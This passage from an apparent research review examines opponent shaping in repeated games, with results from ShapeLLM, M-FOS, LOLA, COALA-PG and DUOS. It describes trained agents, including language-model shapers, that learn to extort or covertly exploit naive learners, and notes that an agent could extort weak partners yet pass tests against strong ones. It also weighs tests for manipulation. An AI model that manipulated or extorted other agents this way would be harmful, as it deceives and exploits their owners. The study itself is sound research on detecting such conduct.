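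The shaper also sees more than the learner does. To control for this, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners in which one player saw counts of the outcomes in the current episode. The counts made no difference in matching pennies or in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players still got 1.00. In chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 and its partner 1.38, but this gap came from the players' starting policies, not the counts. When different letters stood for the partner's moves, the partner began by going straight more often, and the better-informed player got 1.00 in every run.

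The control shows that information about the current episode isn't enough. But the control's counts restarted from zero in each episode, while the shaper's counts covered the whole trial. The shaper also updated less often and aimed at a longer-term payoff, and the control can't separate the effects of these differences.

### Why cooperate for almost nothing?

In the ShapeLLM dilemma, a player's average score per round is 1 plus three times its partner's cooperation rate, minus its own cooperation rate. The reported scores therefore imply that the learner cooperated in more than 99 per cent of rounds and the shaper in about 3 per cent. The learner could have scored at least 1 point a round by always defecting, which is ten times what it got.

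As in Lu and colleagues' version of the dilemma, no fixed strategy can keep a learner's payoff below that of mutual defection once the learner has found its best reply. With these payoffs, the shaper would have to cooperate at least a third as often as the learner, which limits the shaper's payoff to 3.67. ShapeLLM's payoff of 3.96 is above that limit.

M-FOS switched policies to keep its learner earning less than a best reply would have earned, but ShapeLLM did this without switching. It still cooperated only about 3 per cent of the time in test games of 100 rounds, so it wasn't alternating between rewarding the learner and exploiting it. During training it had first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. The learner updated five times for each of the shaper's updates, so it had plenty of time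 to respond to such gradual changes.

More likely, the learner had almost stopped trying anything else. PPO can learn only from moves that a player makes, and each of the learner's updates drew on 100 rounds. If it defected once in 400 rounds, as the scores roughly imply, more than three quarters of its updates included no defection. Even when it did defect, the result would have had little effect on its later behaviour. The model turns its preference between two tokens into a probability with the same S-shaped curve that Lu and colleagues' learners used, and at 99.75 per cent the curve is about a hundredth as steep as at 50 per cent.

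The matching pennies result supports the same conclusion. The learner lost about 99.5 per cent of rounds in a game where a player who chooses by tossing a coin breaks even on average. It must have followed a pattern that the shaper could predict, and departed from it in at most about one round in 200. The pattern wasn't just one repeated move, because the learner played heads and tails equally often.

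Researchers often prevent this by adding an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for keeping choices varied. Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't use one in their main runs. When they listed the moves in reverse order, also without a bonus, both players began by cooperating in about 99 per cent of rounds, and in some runs neither policy changed. Adding an entropy bonus solved the problem, but the bonus faded to zero early in training, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a learner that kept exploring.

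The experiments therefore don't rule out that the learner's lowest scores came partly from a failure of its own training. But lack of exploration can't be the full explanation, because pairs of naive learners with the same settings learned to defect against each other. The learner could therefore discover defection without a shaper's influence. The learners that began by cooperating about a quarter of the time had to learn to cooperate before the shaper could exploit them. Their training also penalised them for drifting too far from the original model, which in their case favoured defection.

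Two results suggest that exploitation can survive some exploration. When the prompt set out the payoffs as a table, the scores imply that learners defected in about 12 per cent of rounds, often enough to learn that defecting earned more, yet they still earned only 0.53. These figures are averages over five runs, however, and may include runs in which the learner hardly ever defected. Khan and colleagues' learners in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma had an entropy bonus, and they still scored only −2.8 against SHAPER. But that bonus was small and shrank over time, and the learners took very large learning steps, which could have made their choices nearly deterministic anyway.

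The evidence fits a two-stage process. The shaper first rewards cooperation until the learner almost never defects, then withdraws the reward when the learner can no longer notice the change. The first stage is shaping in the full sense, while the second depends on a weakness in the learner that its designers might be able to fix.

Researchers could test this by holding the trained shaper fixed and making the learner defect at random in, say, 5 per cent of rounds while it continued to update. Defecting against a partner that nearly always defects earns one point a round more than cooperating. If the learner soon returned to at least 1 point a round, its earlier losses would have depended on its failure to explore. If it didn't, the shaper's control over the learner would be stronger than anyone has yet shown. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each shaper only with the learner it had trained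 with, so it's also unclear how a trained shaper would do against a new learner.

### From two billion parameters upwards

Garcia Segura and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They trained only a small set of weights added to an already small model, and they didn't let the players talk or reason before moving. They leave open whether larger models would be harder to exploit or better at exploiting others. An unofficial summary of the conference version mentions a successful test with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which extends the result to a second family of models but not to a larger size.

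*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a model to account for its influence on its counterpart, and reports better strategic reasoning in models of several sizes. The models trained in self-play, so the gains don't show whether a large model could exploit a naive learner. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) shaped what other agents believe instead of what they learn, in games where players hide their roles.

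ShapeLLM's method also works only on a partner that keeps training on its games with the shaper. A model with fixed weights can't be shaped this way, though it may still adapt to what it reads during a conversation. If an operator retrains a model on records of its dealings with other agents, those agents get a similar chance to shape it, but with far more time between updates than the 20 rounds in these experiments.

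## 2022 to 2026: What happens when the other agent also shapes

When both agents shape, each tries to teach the other to cooperate for a small return. Two fixed extortioners get stuck in mutual defection. Agents that keep learning can do better, and several groups have trained shapers that cooperate fully with each other. Many of these agents still exploit any naive learner.

### Starting with easier partners

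LOLA treats its partner as a naive learner, which is wrong if the partner also uses LOLA. Correcting the mistake leads to a regress, because each agent would have to model a partner that is modelling it. M-FOS avoids this because it needs no model of its partner. But when two M-FOS agents train together, each improves its own way of choosing policies and treats the other's as fixed, just as naive learners treat each other's policies as fixed. Lu and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends heavily on the two agents' initialisation.

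They therefore controlled the starting point by training M-FOS only with naive learners at first, then gradually raising the chance that it would meet another M-FOS agent from 0 to 1. The idea came from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *tracing procedure*, in which players begin with a shared guess about how a rational player would act and then adjust to each other.

After this training, two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives −1, and most of their final policies were close to tit for tat. In chicken they averaged −0.01 each. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in chicken, because each kept going straight to make the other swerve. Since each agent loses 100 points in a crash, they must have crashed in about 86 per cent of rounds.

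Training only with naive learners isn't enough for two shaping agents to do well together. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained M-FOS on the conventional payoffs, both with the schedule and with naive learners only. Two agents trained with the schedule averaged 2.99 of a possible 3 points a round. Two agents trained only with naive learners did slightly worse together than two naive learners do.

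An agent that can shape others can still be exploited by one that looks further ahead. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against LOLA with a genetic algorithm, M-FOS averaged −0.73 and LOLA −2.09, slightly worse than mutual defection. When they used PPO, the two agents cooperated, scoring −1.03 and −1.02. In chicken, whichever agent committed first had the advantage. LOLA began going straight after a single update and beat an M-FOS agent that had to start from a random policy, by 0.87 to −0.94. When M-FOS could also choose its opening policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

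### Two gradients, and what each one teaches

Lu and colleagues' schedule worked, but they didn't explain why a history of exploiting naive learners should lead to cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues found an explanation by studying memory-one players whose gradients they could calculate exactly. Their *learning-aware* agent, which is a shaper in the sense used here, changes its policy in the direction

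p × (shaping gradient) + (1 − p) × (ordinary gradient),

where p is the weight on naive partners. The shaping gradient is the slope of the agent's total payoff over a naive learner's whole series of updates, including the effect of the agent's policy on those updates. The ordinary gradient is the slope of its payoff against another learning-aware agent, whose policy it treats as fixed.

With p = 1, the agent learns to extort, even if it starts by always defecting. An agent that always defects sees only two outcomes, mutual defection and its own defection against a cooperator. Cooperating after the first would reward the learner for defecting, while cooperating after the second would reward it for cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues found that, at this point, the gradient raises only the agent's probability of cooperating after the second outcome. A small increase doesn't yet make cooperation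 profitable for the learner, but it slows the learner's move towards defection, which can already gain the agent more than it loses by cooperating. Across 64 runs, the final policies closely matched Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies, whereas random policies did not.

Meulemans and colleagues next had two agents that had learned to extort play each other, which amounts to setting p to 0. Both became cooperative. Each agent now follows only its own payoff and treats its partner as fixed, so each is a naive learner from the other's point of view, and cooperating with an extortionate partner raises its payoff.

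With their payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2, so by Wolfe and Plotkin's rule, cooperating more benefits a player if its partner's reciprocity is above one half. An extortioner with χ = 3 and the largest possible φ cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects, so its reciprocity is 5/7. Its partner loses 1 point with each extra cooperation and gets back about 1.43. In general, the extortioner's reciprocity is (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1), which stays above one half however large χ is. Two such extortioners therefore start out earning nothing, but both gain by cooperating more.

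Groups made up entirely of learning-aware agents, where p is 0 from the beginning, ended in mutual defection. These agents follow the same ordinary gradient that led the two extortioners to cooperate, but they haven't first learned to reciprocate, and the gradient doesn't push them toward reciprocating any more than it pushes naive learners.

Groups that mixed naive learners with learning-aware agents reached cooperation without separate stages of training. Training against naive learners moves an agent's policy from defection towards extortion, and training against other learning-aware agents moves it from extortion towards cooperation. Mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium in these groups. Agents that began with only a 1 per cent chance of cooperating quickly learned to shape naive learners. They took longer to cooperate with each other, because shaping naive learners gave them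 no reason to cooperate on the first move. Mutual tit for tat isn't an equilibrium either, since an agent can teach naive learners faster by deviating from it slightly. The policies that replaced it still cooperated fully with each other.

So the cooperation among the far-sighted agents depends on training against short-sighted ones. In this version, the naive learners can also benefit, because a memory-one agent uses the same probabilities with everyone. If two copies of it cooperate in every round, it must open with cooperation and keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, so a naive learner that has learned to cooperate fully would also get the full reward.

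The same two gradients explain why LOLA cooperates with itself in the prisoner's dilemma. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. After one or two simulated updates, this learner still resembles the real partner, so LOLA's gradient combines shaping with a response to another shaper. After 20 updates, the learner no longer resembles the partner, and only the incentive to extort is left. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents looking 20 updates ahead did badly together, although neither had become an unconditional defector. Each was trying to extort the other, and a new naive learner facing one of their policies gave in to the extortion. Adding the ordinary gradient back improved the pair's results.

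### Agents that can tell whom they are playing

Meulemans and colleagues then replaced the memory-one players with recurrent networks that remember earlier episodes. Each run had 20 episodes of ten rounds, and three quarters of the partners were naive learners. An agent had to work out from the play alone which kind of partner it had.

The trained agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. In a separate test with only naive partners, they cooperated often in the early episodes to get the learner to cooperate, then exploited it towards the end. Memory thus removes the protection that naive learners had in the simpler version, because an agent that recognises its partner can offer fair terms only to partners able to retaliate.

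These results required a new training method, *COALA-PG*, which corrects for how naive learners update. Each learner played 16 games in parallel and averaged over them, so one move by the shaper had only a sixteenth of its usual influence on the learner's next policy. M-FOS's training rule doesn't account for this averaging, so it gives the current episode 16 times too much weight relative to later ones. Agents trained with that rule on the same networks defected from the start, and groups of them ended in mutual defection. A COALA-PG agent could still lead an M-FOS agent to cooperate, and the two averaged 0.850 and 0.853, where mutual cooperation gives 1.

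Lee and colleagues reproduced this work only in part. No code was available, so they rebuilt the method from its description. Their version learned to shape naive learners faster than the original, but in mixed groups it reached a recovery score of only 0.035, against their pass mark of 0.5. A detail of the reconstruction may have caused the failure, but the claim that such networks learn to cooperate in mixed groups still lacks independent confirmation.

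Meulemans and colleagues also used *CleanUp-lite*, a game in which two players pick apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt. Either player can clean the river or zap the other, which freezes them for five steps. COALA-PG agents led naive learners to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. The learners still earned more with these agents than with agents trained by the other methods, because there were more apples to pick. Khan and colleagues' grid version of the prisoner's dilemma had a similar result. In both games, a partner that works harder creates more for both players to collect, so the shaper's interests and the learner's are less opposed.

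### Adapting within a single game

In all of these experiments, the victim changes its weights between episodes. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent with fixed weights can be just as open to extortion if it adapts during the game. Language models adapt this way when they adjust to the contents of their prompt, which is known as *in-context learning*.

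Weis and colleagues trained small sequence models on 100-round games. Each model played half its games against another learning model and half against memory-one players whose five cooperation probabilities were drawn uniformly at random. It saw only the history of the current game. One training method was standard reinforcement learning. In the other, the model learned to predict how games unfold and then favoured moves it predicted would be followed by higher payoffs. With both methods, the learning models came to cooperate with each other on average across all ten runs. The group contained no naive learners, and the models were not separated into fast and slow learners.

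They then took the process apart using the second method:

1. They trained a model only against random memory-one players. It learned to identify the type of partner it had and to move towards the best reply within the same game.
2. They froze this model's weights and trained a new model against it. The new model learned to extort it, by making cooperation the reply that the frozen model's adaptation led to.
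3. They took two models that had learned to extort in this way and trained them against each other. Each led the other to cooperate more during a game, and training then made the cooperation permanent.

The second step matters most for naive learners. ShapeLLM required a partner that was still training, but here the victim's weights never changed, and its adaptation alone was enough for another agent to exploit it. However, the frozen model had trained only on this game, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an agent could exploit a general-purpose language model.

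Two further tests ended in mutual defection. In one, the models trained only with each other, so they never had to learn to identify a partner. In the other, each model received a label showing when it faced another learner, along with the exact probabilities of any memory-one player it faced. A model with this label can use separate policies for learners and for other players, so its habit of adapting never carries over to its games with learners. Neither model can shape the other, which leaves both in the same position as two naive learners.

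Weis and colleagues used a small game and present their results mainly as charts of average payoffs. But Meulemans and colleagues found the same mechanism using a different method. In both studies, a shaper starts to cooperate because it can itself be shaped.

### A learning rule that sees only its own experience

DUOS, Lee and colleagues' own method, is a learning rule that a network discovered. After each 20-round match, a small network takes as input how often each outcome occurred, what the partner did next and what the agent earned. It outputs how far to raise or lower each of the agent's five cooperation probabilities. The agent has access to its own payoffs but not to its partner's payoffs, policy or learning rule.

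Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise the agent's average payoff over 100 matches, always beginning from a random policy. At first, 40 per cent of the training was against copies, 40 per cent against naive learners, and the rest against players that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. They then froze the rule and tested it on the conventional payoffs over 50 matches.

When DUOS played a naive learner, both began by cooperating about half the time. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. At those rates, DUOS would get about 4.4 points a round and the learner about 0.6. Over all 50 matches, DUOS averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.90, less than the 1 point it would have got from mutual defection.

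Lee and colleagues tested which kind of exploitation this was by replaying the matches with DUOS using its final policy throughout. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. A fixed extortionate strategy would have taught the learner to cooperate, so DUOS's final policy was not extortionate. In the original matches, the learner had learned to cooperate from DUOS's earlier policies and kept cooperating after it no longer had a reason to.

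It's less clear why the learner was so slow to react. Its steps were at least 2.5 times as large as those of any naive learner in DUOS's training, so a small step size can't be the reason. Large steps may have made it so certain to cooperate in some situations that it hardly responded to new evidence, which may also have happened to ShapeLLM's learners.

Against a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds over the 50 matches and in 99.8 per cent by the end. Copies trained from different random starting points also cooperated with each other. But Lee and colleagues made this easier by crediting each of two copies in training with the average of both payoffs, so a copy had nothing to gain by exploiting another. Their result shows that one rule can cooperate with copies of itself and exploit a naive learner without being told which it faces. It doesn't show that a purely selfish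 rule would come to do so. The work of Meulemans and of Weis is better evidence for that.

### Shapers that don't yield

Lee and colleagues also ran tournaments in which DUOS played other shapers. The M-FOS and SHAPER agents in these tournaments had trained only with naive learners. DUOS played chicken with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. In this version of chicken, each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. The table gives the average payoff per round of the player on the left against the partner at the top.

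| | Dilemma: M-FOS | Dilemma: SHAPER | Dilemma: DUOS | Chicken: M-FOS | Chicken: SHAPER | Chicken: DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 1.08 | 1.57 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.74 |
| M-FOS | – | 1.42 | 2.00 | – | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| SHAPER | 1.35 | – | 2.13 | 0.26 | – | 0.27 |
| DUOS | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.93 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 2.92 |

In the dilemma, M-FOS and SHAPER scored 3.88 and 3.53 against a naive learner but only 1.42 and 1.35 against each other. DUOS had the highest average score in the tournament, 2.18, although it scored less than its partner in six of its eight pairings. It did well because it exploited the naive learner and often reached some cooperation with the others.

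In chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER had learned that going straight makes a partner swerve, which earned each of them about 3.9 against a naive learner. When they played each other, neither swerved and they crashed most of the time. DUOS didn't yield to them either, and did just as badly. Resisting can earn less than giving in when the worst outcome for both players is that neither yields. The naive learner swerved and collected nearly 1 point a round against the same two opponents, and it finished second of seven in this tournament, just ahead of DUOS.

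Lee and colleagues tried to prepare DUOS for hostile partners by training it against them. In each of six rounds, they froze the rule and trained a new network, an *exploiter*, to earn as much as possible from it. The exploiter could see DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. They then added the exploiters to DUOS's training partners and resumed training. To measure the effect, they trained another exploiter against the finished rule.

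In matching pennies, the new exploiter won 0.376 points a round from the original rule and 0.144 from the retrained one. A player who tosses a coin would have lost nothing, but could not have won the 0.19 points a round that DUOS took from a naive learner. A player that tries to exploit others therefore seems to run some risk of being exploited. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra training did not detectably change DUOS's tournament score, which was 2.16 before and 2.18 after.

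### What a naive learner gets out of this

Cooperation between shapers doesn't extend to a learner that can't shape. In the dilemma, M-FOS, SHAPER and a second DUOS each scored over a point a round more against DUOS than a naive learner did. But M-FOS scored less against SHAPER than the naive learner did, so the ability to shape didn't help against every partner.

A naive learner also can't count on shapers to treat it better once they have learned to cooperate with each other. Meulemans and colleagues' agents needed naive partners in order to learn to cooperate among themselves, and they kept extorting the naive partners afterwards. The learner does better if the shaper can't tell it apart from another shaper, or if the game gives the shaper a reason to keep its partner productive, as in CleanUp-lite.

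A naive learner's designers can stop it from updating and have it keep to a reciprocal or unbending strategy, so that a shaper can't steer it. They can also replace the learning rule. DUOS can compete without privileged information. In Lee and colleagues' tournaments, the naive learner received its partner's exact policy and still lost to DUOS, which never saw its partner's policy. The outcome depended on how each agent used its experience.

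So far this works only in very small games, and Lee and colleagues trained a separate rule for almost every game. In the Coin Game, DUOS learned a rule that was practically the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. It averaged −0.37 points a step against SHAPER, which averaged 0.13.

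## 2019 to 2026: Telling exploitation from legitimate influence

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained all their shapers with the same method. The prisoner's dilemma shaper left the learner with a tenth of the payoff from mutual defection, while the stag hunt shaper tripled the learner's payoff. Their ethics statement presents shaping both as a way to promote coordination and as a risk. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise lists extortion among the dangers of advanced AI and opponent shaping among the ways to reduce conflict. A fixed extortioner is harder to judge than either of these shapers, because its victim gets less than a fair partner would allow but more than it would get from mutual defection.

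Punishment doesn't distinguish exploitation from legitimate influence, because it often sustains cooperation too. A contract may penalize either party for breaking it, and tit for tat punishes defection just as an extortioner does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defines coercion as getting something from another through threats or force, and notes that it draws on the same skills as cooperation. An agent that understands its partner can find a joint gain or a weakness, and an agent that can bind itself can make credible promises or threats.

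Researchers who study how AI systems manipulate people have proposed more specific tests. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found that definitions of manipulation depend on four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues had recommender systems and chatbots in mind, but the same concepts apply to learners in games, where some of the four can be calculated.

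### Better off than what?

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. This requires a baseline, a description of what would have happened otherwise. For a recommender system, the user's initial state is a poor baseline, because people change anyway and many changes are good for them. Some researchers instead estimate how the user would have changed with no recommender. But "no recommender" could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

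The same problem arises with the χ = 3 extortioner, which leaves a fully cooperating learner with 1.91 points a round. The learner would typically get about 1 with another naive learner, so by that baseline the extortioner helps it. The extortioner harms the learner if the baseline is a tit-for-tat player, with which the learner could get 3, or an unconditional cooperator, against which the learner would learn to defect and get 5. By the last baseline even tit for tat harms the learner, because it stops the learner from taking advantage of its partner. Choosing a baseline therefore involves a judgement about what the learner is entitled to.

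A deal can be exploitative even if both sides gain from it. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called such cases mutually advantageous exploitation. A driver stranded in the snow may gladly pay ten times the usual price for a tow and still have a reasonable complaint. This report uses fair cooperation as the baseline for exploitation, corresponding to the usual price in that example, because the extortioner could have led the same learner to 3 points a round by giving up 0.73 points a round itself.

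Fair cooperation is easy to identify only when the players' positions are interchangeable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points to a large literature on *bargaining solutions*, rules for choosing an outcome when preferences conflict. Two of these rules give different answers for Garcia Segura and colleagues' modified dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives the shaper 6 and the learner 3, and mutual defection gives each 1. John Nash's rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains over disagreement. If disagreement means mutual defection, that outcome is mutual cooperation, with a product of 5 × 2 = 10. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rule gives each player the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain, which results in 4.86 for the shaper and 3.19 for the learner. The learner actually got 2.86, which is close to the 3 it would get under Nash's rule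 but a third of a point below its share under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Under either rule, the shaper can get substantially more than the learner without exploiting it.

Average payoffs can also hide what happens to individual learners. In chicken, ShapeLLM lowers learners' payoffs by an average of one point a round, but some of them would have got 1 anyway, because when two naive learners play each other, one ends up swerving.

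### Would it work on a learner that understood it?

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. In their view, a person who is aware of the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. Taken literally, this test makes all shaping of naive learners covert, even in the stag hunt, because a naive learner treats its partner as fixed. A more useful test is what the learner would do if it understood what the shaper was doing.

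In the stag hunt, a learner that understood what the shaper was doing would hunt stag sooner. In ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma, such a learner would start defecting and get at least 1 point a round. Against the χ = 3 extortioner, the learner's best response depends on whether the extortioner is really committed to its strategy. If it is, full cooperation is still the best reply. People in Wang and colleagues' long game cooperated more when they knew they faced a fixed program. If the extortioner isn't committed, a learner that knows this can hold out for better terms.

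The learner would need to understand the shaper's plan as well as its current policy. Lee and colleagues' naive learners received their partner's exact policy, and DUOS still exploited them because that policy was about to change. For an algorithm, the replay with DUOS's final policy held fixed is a practical approximation to this test because it gives the learner time to respond to that policy. Fixed extortion would still work in such a replay, but DUOS's influence mostly disappeared.

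Fixed extortion is therefore closer to coercion than to manipulation. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition in which coercion limits a target's acceptable choices to one, which the target then rationally chooses. This fits extortion, but it also fits tit for tat, because full cooperation is the best reply to both. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) adds that coercion often involves a threat to make someone worse off in a way they care about. Whether the extortioner makes such a threat again depends on the baseline, meaning what the learner would otherwise have got. "Cooperate or we both get 1" is a threat to a learner that would otherwise have got 3, but closer to an offer to one that would have got 1 anyway.

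Open influence can still be illegitimate. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of guilt trips, which can be manipulative even when the target sees what is going on. They regard covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

### Does the shaper aim at the effect?

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's actions, through the person's behaviour, to the reward. A shaper's moves affect the learner's next policy, which affects the shaper's later payoffs. A naive learner's moves also affect its own later payoffs through the other agent's next policy, but its update rule does not account for this effect.

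Carroll and colleagues describe making this omission deliberately as a possible safeguard. Designers can train a system on an inaccurate causal model in which its outputs don't affect the user, so that it has no incentive to learn to manipulate. The system would then be more like a naive learner, safer for the people it deals with but open to exploitation by other agents.

The incentive exists in both the stag hunt and the dilemma, so it can distinguish shapers from naive learners but can't distinguish good shapers from bad ones. Some researchers classify all intentional influence as manipulation, even when it is harmless. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn, since the program is useful only because it influences them. A similar defence applies to the stag hunt shaper.

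A narrower test is whether the shaper aims at the learner's loss. In matching pennies it has to, because one player's gain is the other's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, ShapeLLM's reward included only its own payoff, so the learner's loss was a side effect. Carroll and colleagues attribute to Baron the view that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A shaper that maximises only its own payoff fits this description well.

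Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal for testing whether a system is pursuing an effect or producing it by accident. The test is whether the system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Khan and colleagues' SHAPER passes, because it stopped trying to teach a learner that no longer updated. A fixed χ = 3 strategy fails, because its four numbers never change, and any intent belongs to whoever chose them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring an AI system's intent from the aims of its designers, its users or the product itself, or else from its foreseeable effects, as in the law of negligence. What is foreseeable depends on what people know at the time. Lu and colleagues didn't expect M-FOS to extort in 2022, but anyone who trains a similar agent now should expect it.

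Intent matters for blame, but it doesn't change what the learner receives. Extortion evolved without anyone intending it in Hilbe and colleagues' simulation of hosts and symbionts, and the symbionts still ended up with almost nothing.

### Can the learner refuse or leave?

In principle, a learner can refuse any of these shapers by defecting, or by hunting hare in the stag hunt. Always refusing the χ = 3 extortioner lowers the learner's score by 0.91 points a round. ShapeLLM's learner would have gained at least 0.90 by refusing, but it had almost stopped trying defection. The option to refuse is therefore weak evidence that a shaper's influence is legitimate, unless the learner can discover when refusing raises its score.

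Leaving is different from refusing, because the learner may find a better partner. Suppose it can get w points a round elsewhere, with w above 1 and no higher than 3. On the conventional payoffs, a learner that cooperates fully with an extortioner gets (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ), so it does better to stay only if

χ ≤ (12 − 2w) / (3(w − 1)).

| Points a round available elsewhere (w) | Largest χ the learner should accept |
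|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.00 |
| 2.0 | 2.67 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 |

A learner should accept no extortion if it has access to a fair partner, but if its only alternative is mutual defection, it gains by accepting any finite χ. In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment on asymmetric power, the alternative was to wait and earn nothing. *Beneficent Intelligence* gives a similar example from the job market. As vacancies move online, firms can demand private information in return for access, and applicants who refuse lose the chance of a job.

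Consent is a related test. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how they want a system to influence them, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. A naive learner can't answer such questions, so its owner would have to. The owner would presumably approve of the stag hunt shaper and object to ShapeLLM in the dilemma. An owner who knew of no better partner might accept the χ = 3 extortioner but still resent its terms.

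### Three shapers, six tests

The table applies the tests to the three cases.

| Test | χ = 3 extortioner | ShapeLLM in the dilemma | ShapeLLM in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's payoff compared with another naive partner | Usually better | Worse | Better on average |
| Compared with mutual defection, or both hunting hare | Better | Worse | Better |
| Compared with fair cooperation | Worse | Worse | About the same |
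| Would it work on a learner that understood it? | Yes, if the commitment is real | No | Yes |
| Does the shaper aim to change the learner? | Only through whoever chose the strategy | Yes | Yes |
| What would the learner lose by refusing? | 0.91 points a round | Nothing | 1 to 3 points a round |

The stag hunt shaper fails only a test that counts all deliberate influence as manipulation. In the prisoner's dilemma, ShapeLLM fails every test that compares payoffs, and its influence depends on the learner not understanding it. The tests disagree only about the χ = 3 extortioner. A learner with no other partner should cooperate with the extortioner, but one could still rightly condemn it for keeping most of the gain.

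*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* asks whether some kinds of commitment favour cooperation over coercion, and suggests that contracts may do so because all parties have to agree to them. An extortioner commits without the learner's agreement; if it needed that agreement, the learner could hold out for χ = 1. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that an agent can use commitments to protect itself from threats as well as to make them. A rule against one-sided commitments would therefore also remove defences such as Chen and Fu's unbending strategies.

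### Measuring extortion from a record of play

All these tests require some knowledge of what the shaper is doing, but often the only evidence is a record of moves. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) measure how close a player's behaviour comes to extortion, using a method that Knight and colleagues first circulated in a 2019 preprint. They calculate how often the player cooperated after each of the four outcomes and treat these frequencies as p₁ to p₄, even if the player's real strategy depends on more than the previous round.

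An extortionate strategy makes the list p̃ = (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄) equal to α(S_X − P1) + β(S_Y − P1) for some numbers α and β, with χ = −β/α. A measured strategy will rarely satisfy this exactly, so Knight and colleagues find the α and β that come closest. The remaining error is

SSE = minimum of ‖α(S_X − P1) + β(S_Y − P1) − p̃‖²,

where SSE stands for the sum of squared errors and the double bars denote the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. On the conventional payoffs this simplifies to

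SSE = p₄² + (3p₁ − 2p₂ − 2p₃ − 1)² / 17.

A player looks extortionate if the SSE is near zero and the estimated χ is above 1. Both conditions are necessary. Always defecting has an SSE of only 0.06, but its estimated χ is −2.9. Win-stay, lose-shift has an estimated χ of 16, but that estimate isn't meaningful because the SSE is 1.24. Knight and colleagues don't set a fixed threshold for the SSE.

Their example is a 20-round match between an extortioner with χ = 2 and strategy (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) and a player that alternates between cooperating and defecting.

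| Last round | Times it occurred | Extortioner cooperated next | Measured probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Extortioner alone cooperated | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Partner alone cooperated | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.33 |
| Both defected | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The measured probabilities don't match any extortionate strategy exactly. The formula gives an SSE of 0.85²/17, or about 0.04. The closest fit has α = 0.08 and β = −0.155, so the estimated χ is 1.94, close to the true value of 2. This accuracy is partly luck, because the estimate would have been 2.72 if the extortioner had cooperated two times out of eight in the third row instead of three.

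Long matches give much better estimates. Knight and colleagues repeated each 2,000-round match 60 times, and their average estimates for extortioners with factors of 2, 3, 4 and 10 were all within 0.01 of the true value. In shorter matches, about ten rounds were enough to show that one of the evolved strategies was not a ZD strategy, but other pairs took longer.

They then ran a tournament with 204 strategies:

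| Strategy | Rank by score | Points per round | Matches won | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved strategy | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Extortioner, χ = 3 | 202 | 1.81 | 86% | 69% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

The extortioners won most of their matches but came near the bottom on points, because they spent so much time in mutual defection. The top strategies, which their designers had trained to maximise their scores, didn't extort each other but behaved extortionately towards some weaker entrants. The same player can therefore have a low SSE against one partner and a high SSE against another, so an agent that extorts weak partners could pass a test with a strong one.

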